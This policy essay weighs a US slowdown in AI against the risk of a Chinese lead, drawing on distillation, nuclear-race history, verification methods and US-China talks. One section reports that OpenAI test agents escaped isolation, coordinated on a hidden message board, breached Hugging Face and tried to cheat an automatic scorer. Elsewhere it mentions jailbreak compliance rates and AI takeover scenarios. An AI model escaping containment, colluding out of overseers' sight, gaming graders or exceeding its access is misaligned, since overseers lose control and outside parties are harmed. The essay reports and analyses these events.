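In distillation, the follower sends a stronger model large numbers of questions, often through many accounts to avoid notice. It discards the bad answers and trains its own model to produce answers similar to the rest. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, of extracting billions of tokens (fragments of text) from American models in this way since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out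 China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that the agencies called the practice the "critical core" of the companies' strategy.

China's Ministry of Commerce replied in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026) that the accusation had no factual or legal basis, that distillation is normal in the industry, and that American companies distil Chinese models as well. At least one has done so. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines used data generated by a Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, to start one stage of training its own model.

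A follower can download a stronger open-weight model and adapt it. These models now flow mostly from China to the West. Sequoia Capital cites a report that Alibaba's Qwen models were the basis for 69% of new adaptations of open models by February 2026, up from 1% two years earlier.

**Staff moves.** Researchers take what they know to their next employer. Yao Shunyu of Tencent, for example, used to work at OpenAI.

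In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

A follower with little compute can't try many ideas that might fail. When a leader shows that an approach works, as OpenAI did with o1, the follower can put all its effort into that approach, even if the leader doesn't explain how it works.

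A pause in American training would affect these channels differently:

| Channel | Effect of an American pause |
|---|---|
| Published methods | Fewer new papers, though companies already publish little |
| Distillation | None until Chinese models match the American ones on sale, after which there is no better model to copy |
| Open weights | Small, because the best open-weight models are Chinese |
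| Staff moves | Possibly more of them, if researchers leave companies that have stopped training |
| Theft | Thieves could still take existing models and code, but little that is new |
| Proof | No new demonstrations from the leader |

An American pause would therefore slow China mainly after it had caught up.

### How fast could China go alone?

Observers disagree about how much of China's progress is its own. Dmitri Alperovitch, a founder of the security company CrowdStrike, thinks distillation explains part of that progress, according to Just Security. In February 2026, OpenAI told Congress that Chinese companies had used "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to extract abilities from American models. Yusuf Mahmood cited this in testimony that April and said distillation had let the companies build nearly equal models without costly innovation.

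In July Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which made the distillation explanation look weaker. According to The Information, the model topped one of the main coding leaderboards, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A model trained only to copy others should not usually beat them. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, said that distillation could not explain Kimi K3's performance, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. His remark carries some weight because OpenAI had been accusing Chinese companies of distillation. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* also concluded that distillation had helped only a little, and that Moonshot AI was solving many of the same problems as the American labs.

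DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so ten billion tokens copied from an American model would be less than a thousandth of that amount. Copied text is far more useful than ordinary web pages, especially for teaching a model to reason or write code, but it cannot replace the chips and data that the first stage of training requires.

China has less compute, however. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI together, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Graylin heard at the Shanghai conference that Chinese laboratories still train their best models mainly on recent Nvidia chips, which they access through partners abroad, and that adapting models to Chinese chips takes engineers a lot of time.

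### What a slower leader would do to the follower

How much China would slow down depends on how much of its speed comes from learning from the United States. Suppose China has stayed four months behind for some time, and so has advanced as fast as the United States. Let *s* be the speed China could reach without American help, as a share of the American speed. The rest of its speed comes from learning, and we can assume that this part shrinks in proportion to the gap, because a smaller gap leaves less to learn. If the gap is *g* months, China's speed is *s* + (1 − *s*)*g*/4.

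If the United States stopped training entirely, China would catch up after 4 ln(1/*s*)/(1 − *s*) months and then continue at speed *s*:

| China's own speed (*s*) | Time to draw level | China's lead after a one-year American pause |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.0 months | 8.0 months |
| 50% | 5.5 months | 3.2 months |
| 25% | 7.4 months | 1.2 months |

The leads are measured in months of progress at today's American rate. China would pass the United States during a one-year pause even if Chinese progress depended heavily on American progress, which is what opponents of a pause worry about. After Kimi K3 appeared, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) expressed a milder version of this worry, that China had shown it could close the gap quickly even if American companies pulled ahead again. But if *s* is 25%, the United States loses much less than the usual argument implies, and a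 six-month pause would still leave it slightly ahead.

Suppose the United States slowed to half speed instead of stopping. If *s* is 25%, the gap would settle at about 1.3 months of progress at today's rate, and China would also slow to half speed. "They won't slow down" would then be false, even though nobody in China had decided to slow down. If *s* is above 50%, China would catch up with the United States and pass it.

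Nobody has measured *s*. China's shortage of compute suggests a low figure and Kimi K3 a higher one. *s* could also change during a pause. Chinese companies that had no one left to copy might put more effort into original research. If American companies rented less computing capacity, chips in data centres abroad would become cheaper, and Chinese companies could use them. American researchers with no models to train might take jobs elsewhere.

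The United States could keep *s* low by enforcing export controls, guarding its companies' models and detecting distillation. According to the April Axios report, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that distilled models may not keep up as companies get better at preventing distillation. These measures would make a unilateral slowdown safer, but they would also make an agreement harder to reach, because China cites them as proof that calls to slow down are meant to contain it.

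### The race against a German bomb

Governments rarely learn how a rival would have behaved if they had chosen differently, but historians now know a good deal about two nuclear races. In both, Americans decided to build a weapon because they feared that another country would build it first.

In December 1938, chemists in Berlin discovered that uranium atoms can split. The physicist Leo Szilard, a refugee from Europe, feared that Hitler would get a bomb. In August 1939 he persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, which pointed out that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. By the end of 1942 the United States was building the factories and laboratories of the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion.

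Germany had a uranium project, but in 1942 its army decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and gave up control of the work. That June, Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading physicist, met the armaments minister, Albert Speer, who later recalled concluding that a bomb would take years. Speer paid for modest research on a reactor, but the German physicists never got one to sustain a chain reaction. In November 1944, American investigators in Strasbourg found papers that showed how little the Germans had done.

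The British secretly recorded Heisenberg and nine other German scientists while holding them at Farm Hall, a country house in England. The transcripts, released in 1992, show that Heisenberg at first refused to believe the news of Hiroshima, because the Germans had thought they were ahead.

So Germany had stopped trying to build a bomb at about the time the United States began trying in earnest. American choices had no visible effect on this, because German leaders knew little about the Manhattan Project and made their decision on other grounds. Szilard's fear was still reasonable in 1939, when nobody outside Germany could know this and a German bomb would have been a disaster. It was a much weaker reason to continue after the Strasbourg papers turned up, but the Americans went on and tested their first bomb two months after Germany surrendered.

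The American bomb project had more effect on the Soviet Union. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing research on fission. He inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, passed bomb designs to Soviet intelligence. A few days after Hiroshima, the American government published a general account of how it had made the bomb, and the Soviet Union translated it. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin greatly expanded the small Soviet project.

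The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was close to a copy of the American plutonium bomb. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviets one or two years. Soviet physicists understood fission and would probably have built a bomb eventually without American help. But they learned from the American project that a bomb was possible, how to build one and, once the Americans had used theirs, that building one was urgent.

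### The hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet test, the physicist Edward Teller and others urged President Harry Truman to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful than an atomic bomb. In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisory committee, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously recommended against a crash programme to build it.

In response to the argument about rivals, most of the members said that an American hydrogen bomb would not deter the Soviet Union from developing its own. If the Soviet Union used one, they said, the United States could retaliate with its large stock of atomic bombs. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested asking all countries to pledge not to develop the weapon. Even without inspectors, they thought, the United States could probably detect a test from a distance.

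On 31 January 1950, Truman asked three of his senior advisers whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb. When they said yes, he replied that "we have no choice". The meeting lasted seven minutes, and Truman did not ask how much harm an American delay would do.

Soviet memoirs and documents published since the late 1980s show that he was right about the Soviet Union. Soviet theorists had started work on a hydrogen bomb by 1946, after receiving intelligence reports about American ideas. By the end of 1948 Andrei Sakharov and his colleagues had a design of their own. Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a weakness and taken advantage of it.

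But American choices may have affected the timing. In late February 1950, less than four weeks after Truman announced his decision, the Soviet government ordered its scientists to develop two designs. It might have done so anyway, since the research was well advanced. The United States tested a device of about 10 megatons in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb of about 0.4 megatons in August 1953. Soviet designers found the two-stage design, which makes bombs in the megaton range practical, in early 1954, after the American test had shown that explosions of that size were possible. They tested it in November 1955 and have always said they worked it out themselves.

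Herbert York, who had directed one of the American weapons laboratories, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could have waited until the Soviet test of 1953 to pursue the hydrogen bomb and still had a comparable weapon at about the same time as the Soviet Union. He argued that its much larger atomic arsenal would have protected it in the meantime. His case didn't rely on Soviet restraint, so the Soviet records opened since then don't refute it. If he was right, the response condition was true and the lead condition was false.

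Sakharov's judgement was about Stalin, who died in March 1953. Stalin's successors agreed to suspend nuclear tests alongside the United States and Britain from 1958 to 1961. A rival's answer can change with its leaders, so a president asking in 1955 or 1958 might have received a different answer from the one Truman would have received in 1950.

### Does racing make a rival race?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum claim that people who present an AI race as inevitable overlook their own power to affect whether one happens. They don't think an all-out race to AGI had begun when they wrote in 2025.

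The Soviet atomic programme supports the claim that countries speed up in response to a rival's progress, since Stalin expanded it enormously after he saw what the Americans could do. The hydrogen bomb is weaker evidence. Germany's programme gives no support, because Germany could not react to an American project it hardly knew about. Chinese officials can follow American AI progress much more easily than Heisenberg could follow the American bomb project, because AI companies announce their progress and sell the results.

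There are signs of such a reaction in AI too. In its September statement, China's Ministry of Commerce promised countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a reason to suppress Chinese companies. Graylin found that Chinese laboratories had reorganised their work around the chip shortage, and thinks these changes will last even if the United States lifts its controls. But these are reactions to American efforts to hold China back. They don't show that Chinese companies speed up whenever American models improve, or would slow down if American companies did.

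Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, share the worry that a country that expects to fall behind may start a war. They also argue that a close race is a reason to stop. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish should run, but two runners who start level should agree to cancel the race. On this view, China catching up would improve the chances of an agreement.

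This conflicts with Amodei's view that a country level with China has no good options. The footrace analogy supports Goldstein and Salib's argument only if the runners can make a deal and check that both keep it. If they can't, each should run as hard as possible, especially when they are level, because each step then matters more.

The Soviet cases also suggest that a rival who speeds up in response to American action won't necessarily slow down when that action stops. Hiroshima drove Stalin to build nuclear weapons faster, but by Sakharov's account American restraint would not have stopped him. The Soviet biological weapons programme grew after the United States gave up its own. American racing can therefore make China go faster even if American restraint alone would not make it stop.

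## Is falling behind worse than the danger of going fast?

Suppose China would continue developing AI if the United States slowed down, and would then take the lead. The argument against slowing still depends on the stakes condition, that falling behind would be worse than the harm that slowing prevents. Falling behind in germ weapons did the United States very little harm. Falling behind in AI would probably do much more, but people disagree about how much, and even more about how likely a disaster is if developers hurry.

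### What a Chinese lead could do

In his January essay, Amodei asks readers to imagine a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that appears in about 2027. It has 50 million inhabitants, each far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, and it acts ten times as fast as people do. He thinks that if one country's armed forces controlled it and no other country had anything similar, the others would be as helpless as mice against humans. Whoever controlled it could direct swarms of armed drones and break into computer systems anywhere.

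He also fears what a dictatorship could do to its own people. Dictators depend on police and soldiers, who sometimes refuse orders. With powerful AI, a government would need far fewer of them. It could search billions of conversations for signs of disloyalty and send each citizen personalized propaganda. People might then have no way to overthrow it.

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) describes two possible futures. In the good one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, which gives democracies time to set the rules for AI. In the bad one, cheap Chinese models and data centres have spread through poorer countries and given Beijing influence there, and Chinese state hackers have got further into American infrastructure. But Chinese models in the bad future are still a few months behind, roughly where they are now. Much of the harm Anthropic describes would therefore come from China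 being close behind, and could happen even if the United States never slowed down.

Prasad and Welch worry that if AI made China's economy grow much faster than America's, China would be able to outproduce America in a long war. They point out that the Allies won the Second World War largely by outproducing their enemies, with help from America's car industry.

### Is there a finish line?

Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins" implies that the race ends. Prasad and Welch compare it to the naval race, in which a country that fell behind could build more ships and catch up. Anthropic also warns that the word "race" gives a false impression of a finish line. If they are right, a year-long Chinese lead would endanger the United States for that year, but it might then recover. A country can lose a war in a year, so this is still serious, but it is much less bad than permanent domination.

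Amodei fears that a runaway in self-improving AI could make a lead permanent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A researcher of China's technology, writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, is sceptical that anyone will gain one. According to an April 2026 article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, AI has no single threshold that confers such an advantage, because competitors keep copying each other's advances.

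The same uncertainty applies to the economy. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) distinguishes temporary gains from advantages that reinforce themselves, and says that an early lead in AGI could produce either.

The evidence so far favours the sceptics. American companies have used AI to speed up their own research, yet Chinese models have stayed within months of theirs. This doesn't rule out a runaway lead later, because the self-improvement that Amodei describes has only just begun.

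### What can an army do with a few months?

A June 2026 article in The Cipher Brief calls a lead of three to six months effectively meaningless in military terms because armed forces take years to absorb AI. But Anthropic claims that a government could deploy a new ability to find software flaws or coordinate drones within weeks.

Both may be right about different weapons. Hackers can use a better model as soon as they get it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected partners in April 2026, can find software flaws and combine them into an attack. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, Chinese hackers could have exploited those flaws before anyone fixed them.

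Drones are different, because a country also needs factories to build them and troops trained to use them. Bauschard wants people who warn of a Chinese lead to say whether the ability they fear works outside the laboratory, and whether the lead would survive the next American release. Grossman (2026), writing for the National Defense University Press, calls the race to deploy ever more powerful models "the wrong race". He thinks the advantage will go to armed forces that collect better data and build their models into working military systems.

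Nuclear weapons also make domination harder. Amodei doubts they would be enough, because powerful AI might find submarines, blind the satellites that detect launches, or take over a country through propaganda without any clear moment to retaliate. He admits that all of this may be infeasible. An attacker would face the same uncertainty, and would be risking its own cities on methods nobody had tried in a war.

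A lead of months could still matter if it tempted a country to start a war. Prasad and Welch fear it might push China to attack Taiwan. They call the pressure to act now or never "temporal claustrophobia" and give Japan in 1941 as an example, when its leaders attacked the United States because they expected to become more dependent on it.

But Japan attacked because it expected its position to get worse, and China might expect the same if the American lead kept growing. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report that warned Beijing might attack Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if it believed American companies were close to AGI. This risk is a reason to avoid a temporary slowdown that lets China catch up and then fall behind again, but it is also a reason to avoid racing for an overwhelming lead.

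### Who would gain from an American lead?

People in China would gain less from an American lead than one might expect. The Chinese government already uses AI for surveillance, including against the Uyghurs, and Amodei thinks that AI-enabled dictatorship may be the "default outcome" there. He writes that even if no country could overpower the others, each could repress its own people. An American lead would not stop this repression unless the United States could deny China the chips to run such systems, or use the lead to win concessions.

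Americans and their allies would gain more. People in Taiwan have the most to lose from a Chinese lead, and an American president is at least answerable to voters. But Amodei ranks democracies with advanced AI second on his list of dangers, after the Chinese Communist Party. Because AI needs so few people to operate it, a handful of officials might command an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. He therefore wants democracies to use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic enemies.

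That line may be hard to hold. The Decoder, a German AI news site, reports that Anthropic has a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million and supplies Claude to classified networks through partners such as Palantir, whose products immigration officers use to track down migrants. The site suggests that Anthropic's products could help strengthen autocracy at home.

For people elsewhere, the main difference may be whose surveillance technology their governments buy and whose companies they depend on. A Chinese lead would probably still be worse for most people in democracies. But only the difference in harm between the two leads matters for the stakes condition, and some of the worst things people fear from a Chinese lead could happen under an American one too.

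### If nobody can control the system

If the leader lost control of its AI, none of the benefits of leading would matter, and it would make no difference to the victims whether the AI was running in the United States or China. In Amodei's thought experiment, the country of geniuses might have goals of its own, and he thinks it would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to.

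Some people who build these systems think this could happen soon. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that his colleagues "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, agreed and put the chance above 10% within ten years, according to Trent's *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026). Trent regards such warnings as Anthropic's marketing. Amodei thinks such a disaster is neither inevitable nor probable on theoretical grounds, but that the danger is real because AI systems misbehave in so many strange ways.

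If every developer runs the same risk of causing a disaster, none of them gains anything by finishing first. But stopping alone would not prevent the disaster, because a rival could still cause it, so this reasoning mainly supports a slowdown that includes the rival.

### Could a careful developer go first?

In his November essay, Amodei writes that the chance of disaster from AI isn't fixed, like a roll of the dice, but depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it and whether they hold it back when something seems wrong. If he is right, it matters who builds the most powerful system, and a careful developer might lower the danger by building it first. His September warning about a Chinese lead relied on this view, since he credited American companies with "carefully preventing" the alignment risks.

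For this to work, the careful developer must be much more careful than its rival, and the race must not force it to drop its precautions. Its system must also give some protection against the rival's careless system, which arrives later.

Suppose a careful developer's system has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, a careless developer's has a 20% chance, and both developers will eventually build their systems. The table shows the total chance of disaster. In the last column, the careful developer rushes to be first, which raises its system's risk to 15%.

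| Protection that the first system gives against the second | Careful developer first | Careless developer first | Careful developer first, but rushed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 24% | 32% |
| Removes half the risk | 14.5% | 22% | 23.5% |
| Removes all the risk | 5% | 20% | 15% |

If the first AI gives no protection against a later, dangerous one, it makes no difference who builds first. If it gives partial protection, going first helps a lot as long as the developer stays careful, but rushing to be first is slightly worse than letting the careless developer win. Amodei expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against badly built AI. The Firefox repairs are an example of this in cybersecurity, but nobody has shown that one country's AI could contain another's that had escaped its makers' control.

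Some evidence suggests that American companies are more careful than Chinese ones. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. But these figures concern disclosure and misuse, so they are weak evidence about which country's companies are more likely to lose control of a model. The Chinese government may also be quick to stop a system that threatened its power.

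The race can reduce whatever difference there is. Anthropic warns that if the two countries are nearly tied, companies in both will feel pressure to release models without prudent safety measures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic adds to this pressure by racing to the front, because its progress makes others race too. He also thinks its best practices are still "woefully inadequate". Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but says his strategy does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

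Money is another pressure. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He doubts that the companies can police themselves, because new technologies tend to develop in whatever direction is most profitable unless regulation changes the incentives.

### The break-in of July 2026

The best public evidence of how careful the leaders are comes from OpenAI. In July 2026 the company was testing how well several of its models could hack. Agents that were supposed to work alone, without internet access, got around the controls and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, and into part of OpenAI's own research network.

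Two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, investigated the attack with OpenAI's cooperation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents coordinated it over several days on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators. The agents' most common reason for joining was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting answers they had got by cheating.

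OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows that the company had missed a warning. In late May, a team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what this meant. They fixed the problem and resumed the tests. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July, and OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own models until 20 July.

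The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a rule that required safety tests only before release would not have covered it.

The incident weakens the claim that the American leaders are "carefully preventing" such risks. OpenAI did not want to cause harm and had plenty of money for security, but it still lost track of hundreds of agents for more than a week. Amodei says that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reported that laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments.

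The race isn't clearly to blame, though. OpenAI traced the behaviour to faults in training, such as rewarding agents that cheated, and to test questions so hard that the agents kept looking for ways around them. Resuming the tests within days looks hasty, but the company might have done the same without competitors. The outside investigators did not judge its safeguards, which their agreement with OpenAI excluded.

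OpenAI also took care in how it responded. It locked away the model, delayed some of its most advanced training, let outsiders read about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and published a technical report. A company that disclosed less might have a worse accident without outsiders learning of it. If American companies are safer than Chinese ones, it may be more because of how they respond to accidents than how well they prevent them.

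### What would extra time buy?

Slowing down is worth the risk of losing the lead only if developers use the time to make AI safer. Amodei thought the models of 2023 were too weak for that work, but he calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

The break-in shows what he means. In 2023, nobody could have studied a thousand agents plotting to cheat. The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices, and the transcripts covered only one week of activity. Agents had been using such message boards during training since May, but the investigators did not examine that use. With another year, researchers could study it and test changes to training before the next generation arrived.

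There are reasons to doubt this. The models that worry people most do not exist yet, and they may differ as much from today's as today's do from those of 2023. In 2028, people might therefore say that the models of 2026 were too weak to teach anyone much, as Amodei himself said of the 2023 models in objecting to a pause. He also writes that a model can behave well in tests and badly elsewhere, so a year of successful tests would not prove that the next model was safe.

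Some uses of extra time don't require strong models. Amodei says that society needs more time to deliberate about AI, and legislators and the public could have started deliberating in 2023. So even by his own reasoning, a pause then might have helped a little, though six months would not have been enough to accomplish much.

Mowshowitz thinks Amodei merely asserts that good management and moderate caution can make the danger very small. If making AI safe requires scientific ideas that nobody has had yet, an extra year or two may achieve little. That could be a reason either to give up on slowing down or to demand a much longer halt.

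Time gained by slowing down could also be used to prepare for things going wrong. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to put avoiding strategic disaster ahead of winning the race or restricting its pace. They propose making AI systems and the industry around them more resilient, and developing ways to counter an enemy's AI weapons. This work is useful at any speed, but a slower pace would leave more time to finish it.

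### Why people who agree about China still disagree

Suppose three people agree that a certain slowdown would raise the chance of a Chinese lead by 20 percentage points, and agree on how bad that lead would be. They disagree about the chance that someone's AI will cause a disaster if nobody slows down. The table shows, for each person, how many times worse than a Chinese lead a disaster must be for the slowdown to be worthwhile.

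| Chance of disaster without a slowdown | If slowing removes half the danger | If slowing removes a tenth of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 times | 200 times |
| 10% | 4 times | 20 times |
| 20% | 2 times | 10 times |

The person who says 1% will probably oppose the slowdown and the person who says 20% will probably support it, even though they agree on every question about Beijing. The columns matter too, because someone who thinks disaster is quite likely but that time would hardly help may also oppose a short slowdown.

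People also differ about how much worse extinction would be than dictatorship. Someone who thinks permanent dictatorship is nearly as bad as extinction would reject this slowdown even at 20%. Someone who thinks dictatorships eventually fall might accept it at 1%, because extinction is final.

Prasad and Welch wanted the United States to increase its lead "unless existential safety concerns regarding AI development become overwhelming", but did not say how high the chance of disaster would have to be. A person who thinks a disaster would be four times as bad as a Chinese lead, and that slowing would halve the chance of one, would favor slowing only if the chance without slowing were above 10%.

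## Can a rival be bound or held back instead?

Someone who thinks a Chinese lead would be worse than the dangers of rushing could still support a slowdown that China joined, or one during which China could not catch up. The argument against slowing therefore holds only if no such arrangement would prevent a Chinese lead with less harm, which is the alternatives condition. In 2026 the United States talked to China about AI and restricted its access to AI chips, sometimes in the same week, but it never proposed a mutual slowdown.

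### What Trump and Xi agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks then lapsed until May 2026, when Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to restart them. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that former American officials thought talks would help Washington even without a deal, because it would learn about China's advances and weaknesses.

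Just before Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but saw an opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks. The outcome roughly matched this view. The two governments had already held a first session on AI during trade talks that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During the visit they agreed to continue it as a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another session by November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

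The White House announced that the United States and China had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it, but the Chinese version of the agreement uses "AI" throughout. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two versions side by side.

Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents were serious enough to report. In mid-November, neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A hotline also helps only after someone has noticed the problem, and in July OpenAI took at least nine days to connect the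 attack on Hugging Face with its own agents.

During Xi's visit, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). About a week after Xi left, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported. He also announced a voluntary accord signed by the leaders of six large American technology companies.

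The talks went on anyway. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). The only specific commitment Bessent described was about weapons. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", which is a much looser limit. The dialogue seems not to have held a separate session in November.

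At Shenzhen, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The meeting is not evidence that China would accept or refuse a limit, because Xi did not offer to slow down and Washington did not propose one.

### Would a threat to trade change China's answer?

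In October, Goldstein and Salib proposed threatening to throttle trade unless China joins a mutual slowdown. They expect China to refuse a deal that keeps it in second place. If both countries slowed down at the same rate, China would stay in second place because the gap on the day they signed would never close.

Suppose leading in AI is worth 100 to China, and China sees a 20% chance of overtaking the United States if neither slows down. Racing is then worth 20. A deal that kept China in second place would offer it only a lower risk of disaster. If China values that at 5, the threatened penalty for refusing would have to be greater than 15. If the deal also left China a 10% chance of leading, it would be worth 15, and a penalty slightly above 5 would be enough. If Chinese leaders came to value the lower risk at 25, they would sign even the first deal without any threat. Better terms or better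 evidence of danger can therefore replace some of the pressure.

Countries sometimes accept second place. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan could have three tons of battleship for every five that Britain and the United States each had. Japan signed partly because it could not afford a race against American shipyards, but many of its officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 it gave notice that it would leave. The Soviet Union, by contrast, signed its first limits on long-range missiles in 1972, when it had roughly caught up. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, wants a similar détente based on AI arms control, though in June he saw little sign of one. If China is more like the Soviet Union than like Japan in 1922, it may not sign an agreement until it has caught up. The United States would then have no lead to protect it if China cheated.

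The other difficulty is making the threat believable. In April 2025 the United States raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 145%. China answered with tariffs of 125% and restricted exports of the rare earth metals that American factories need. Both sides backed down within about a month. A government that was very frightened of AI might accept more economic damage than these two did over trade. But the United States would first need a president who wanted the slowdown.

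### What could inspectors check?

Each side would also want to know whether the other was keeping its word. Most proposals for checking this focus on computers, which are much easier to find than ideas.

| Method | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips as they leave the factory | How many exist and who bought them | Chips already sold or smuggled |
| Satellite images and electricity records | Large data centres | Small sites, and what the computers are doing |
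| Monitoring devices in or beside the chips | Whether many chips are training one model | Chips without the devices, or with altered ones |
| Inspectors who re-run samples of logged work | Whether a data centre did the work it declared | Work done somewhere else |
| Interviews and rewards for whistleblowers | Secret projects | Small teams whose members trust one another |

Epoch AI's study of the Horinger data centre shows how much outsiders can learn without permission. But its analysts could not tell from satellite photographs whether the chips were training a model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors on site could find out, because chips that train a large model together exchange data constantly, whereas chips that serve customers can work in small groups.

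In a 2025 report on verifying international AI agreements, Mauricio Baker and colleagues concluded that governments could eventually combine six largely independent kinds of check, from security features inside chips to whistleblower programmes. But many of the devices governments would need had not yet been built or thoroughly tested.

Pacing would be harder to check than a pause in one respect. Any large training run would breach a pause, but under pacing both countries would keep training, so inspectors would have to judge how fast the models were improving. They would need to test the models, and each government would worry that the other's inspectors were stealing its companies' methods.

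### Small projects and better methods

One of the strictest recent proposals is a draft treaty that researchers at MIRI published in November 2025. It would ban training runs of more than 10^24 calculations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 took by outside estimates. Anyone with more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. An H100 can do about 10^15 calculations a second, so 16 of them at full speed would take two years to reach the limit. A thousand hidden H100s could pass it in under two weeks. They would use about 1.5 megawatts, no more than many factories do, so satellites would probably not find them.

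A hidden project of that size would still need a long time to catch up. Suppose the leader trained its last model on a data centre as large as Colossus 2, with a bit over 1.1 million H100s' worth of capacity, and then stopped. On the estimate that Carlsmith cites, the computing needed for a given ability halves every eight months. If a hidden project trains for as long as the leader did, it can match the leader's last model after this many years:

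| Hidden chips (in H100s) | If the computing needed halves every 8 months | If it halves every 16 months |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.3 years | 4.7 years |
| 10,000 | 4.6 years | 9.1 years |
| 1,000 | 6.8 years | 13.5 years |

The largest project would catch up soonest, but it would also be the easiest to find, since it would need a site bigger than Horinger. On these figures, a pause could hold for more than four years if inspectors could reliably find any site with more than 10,000 chips.

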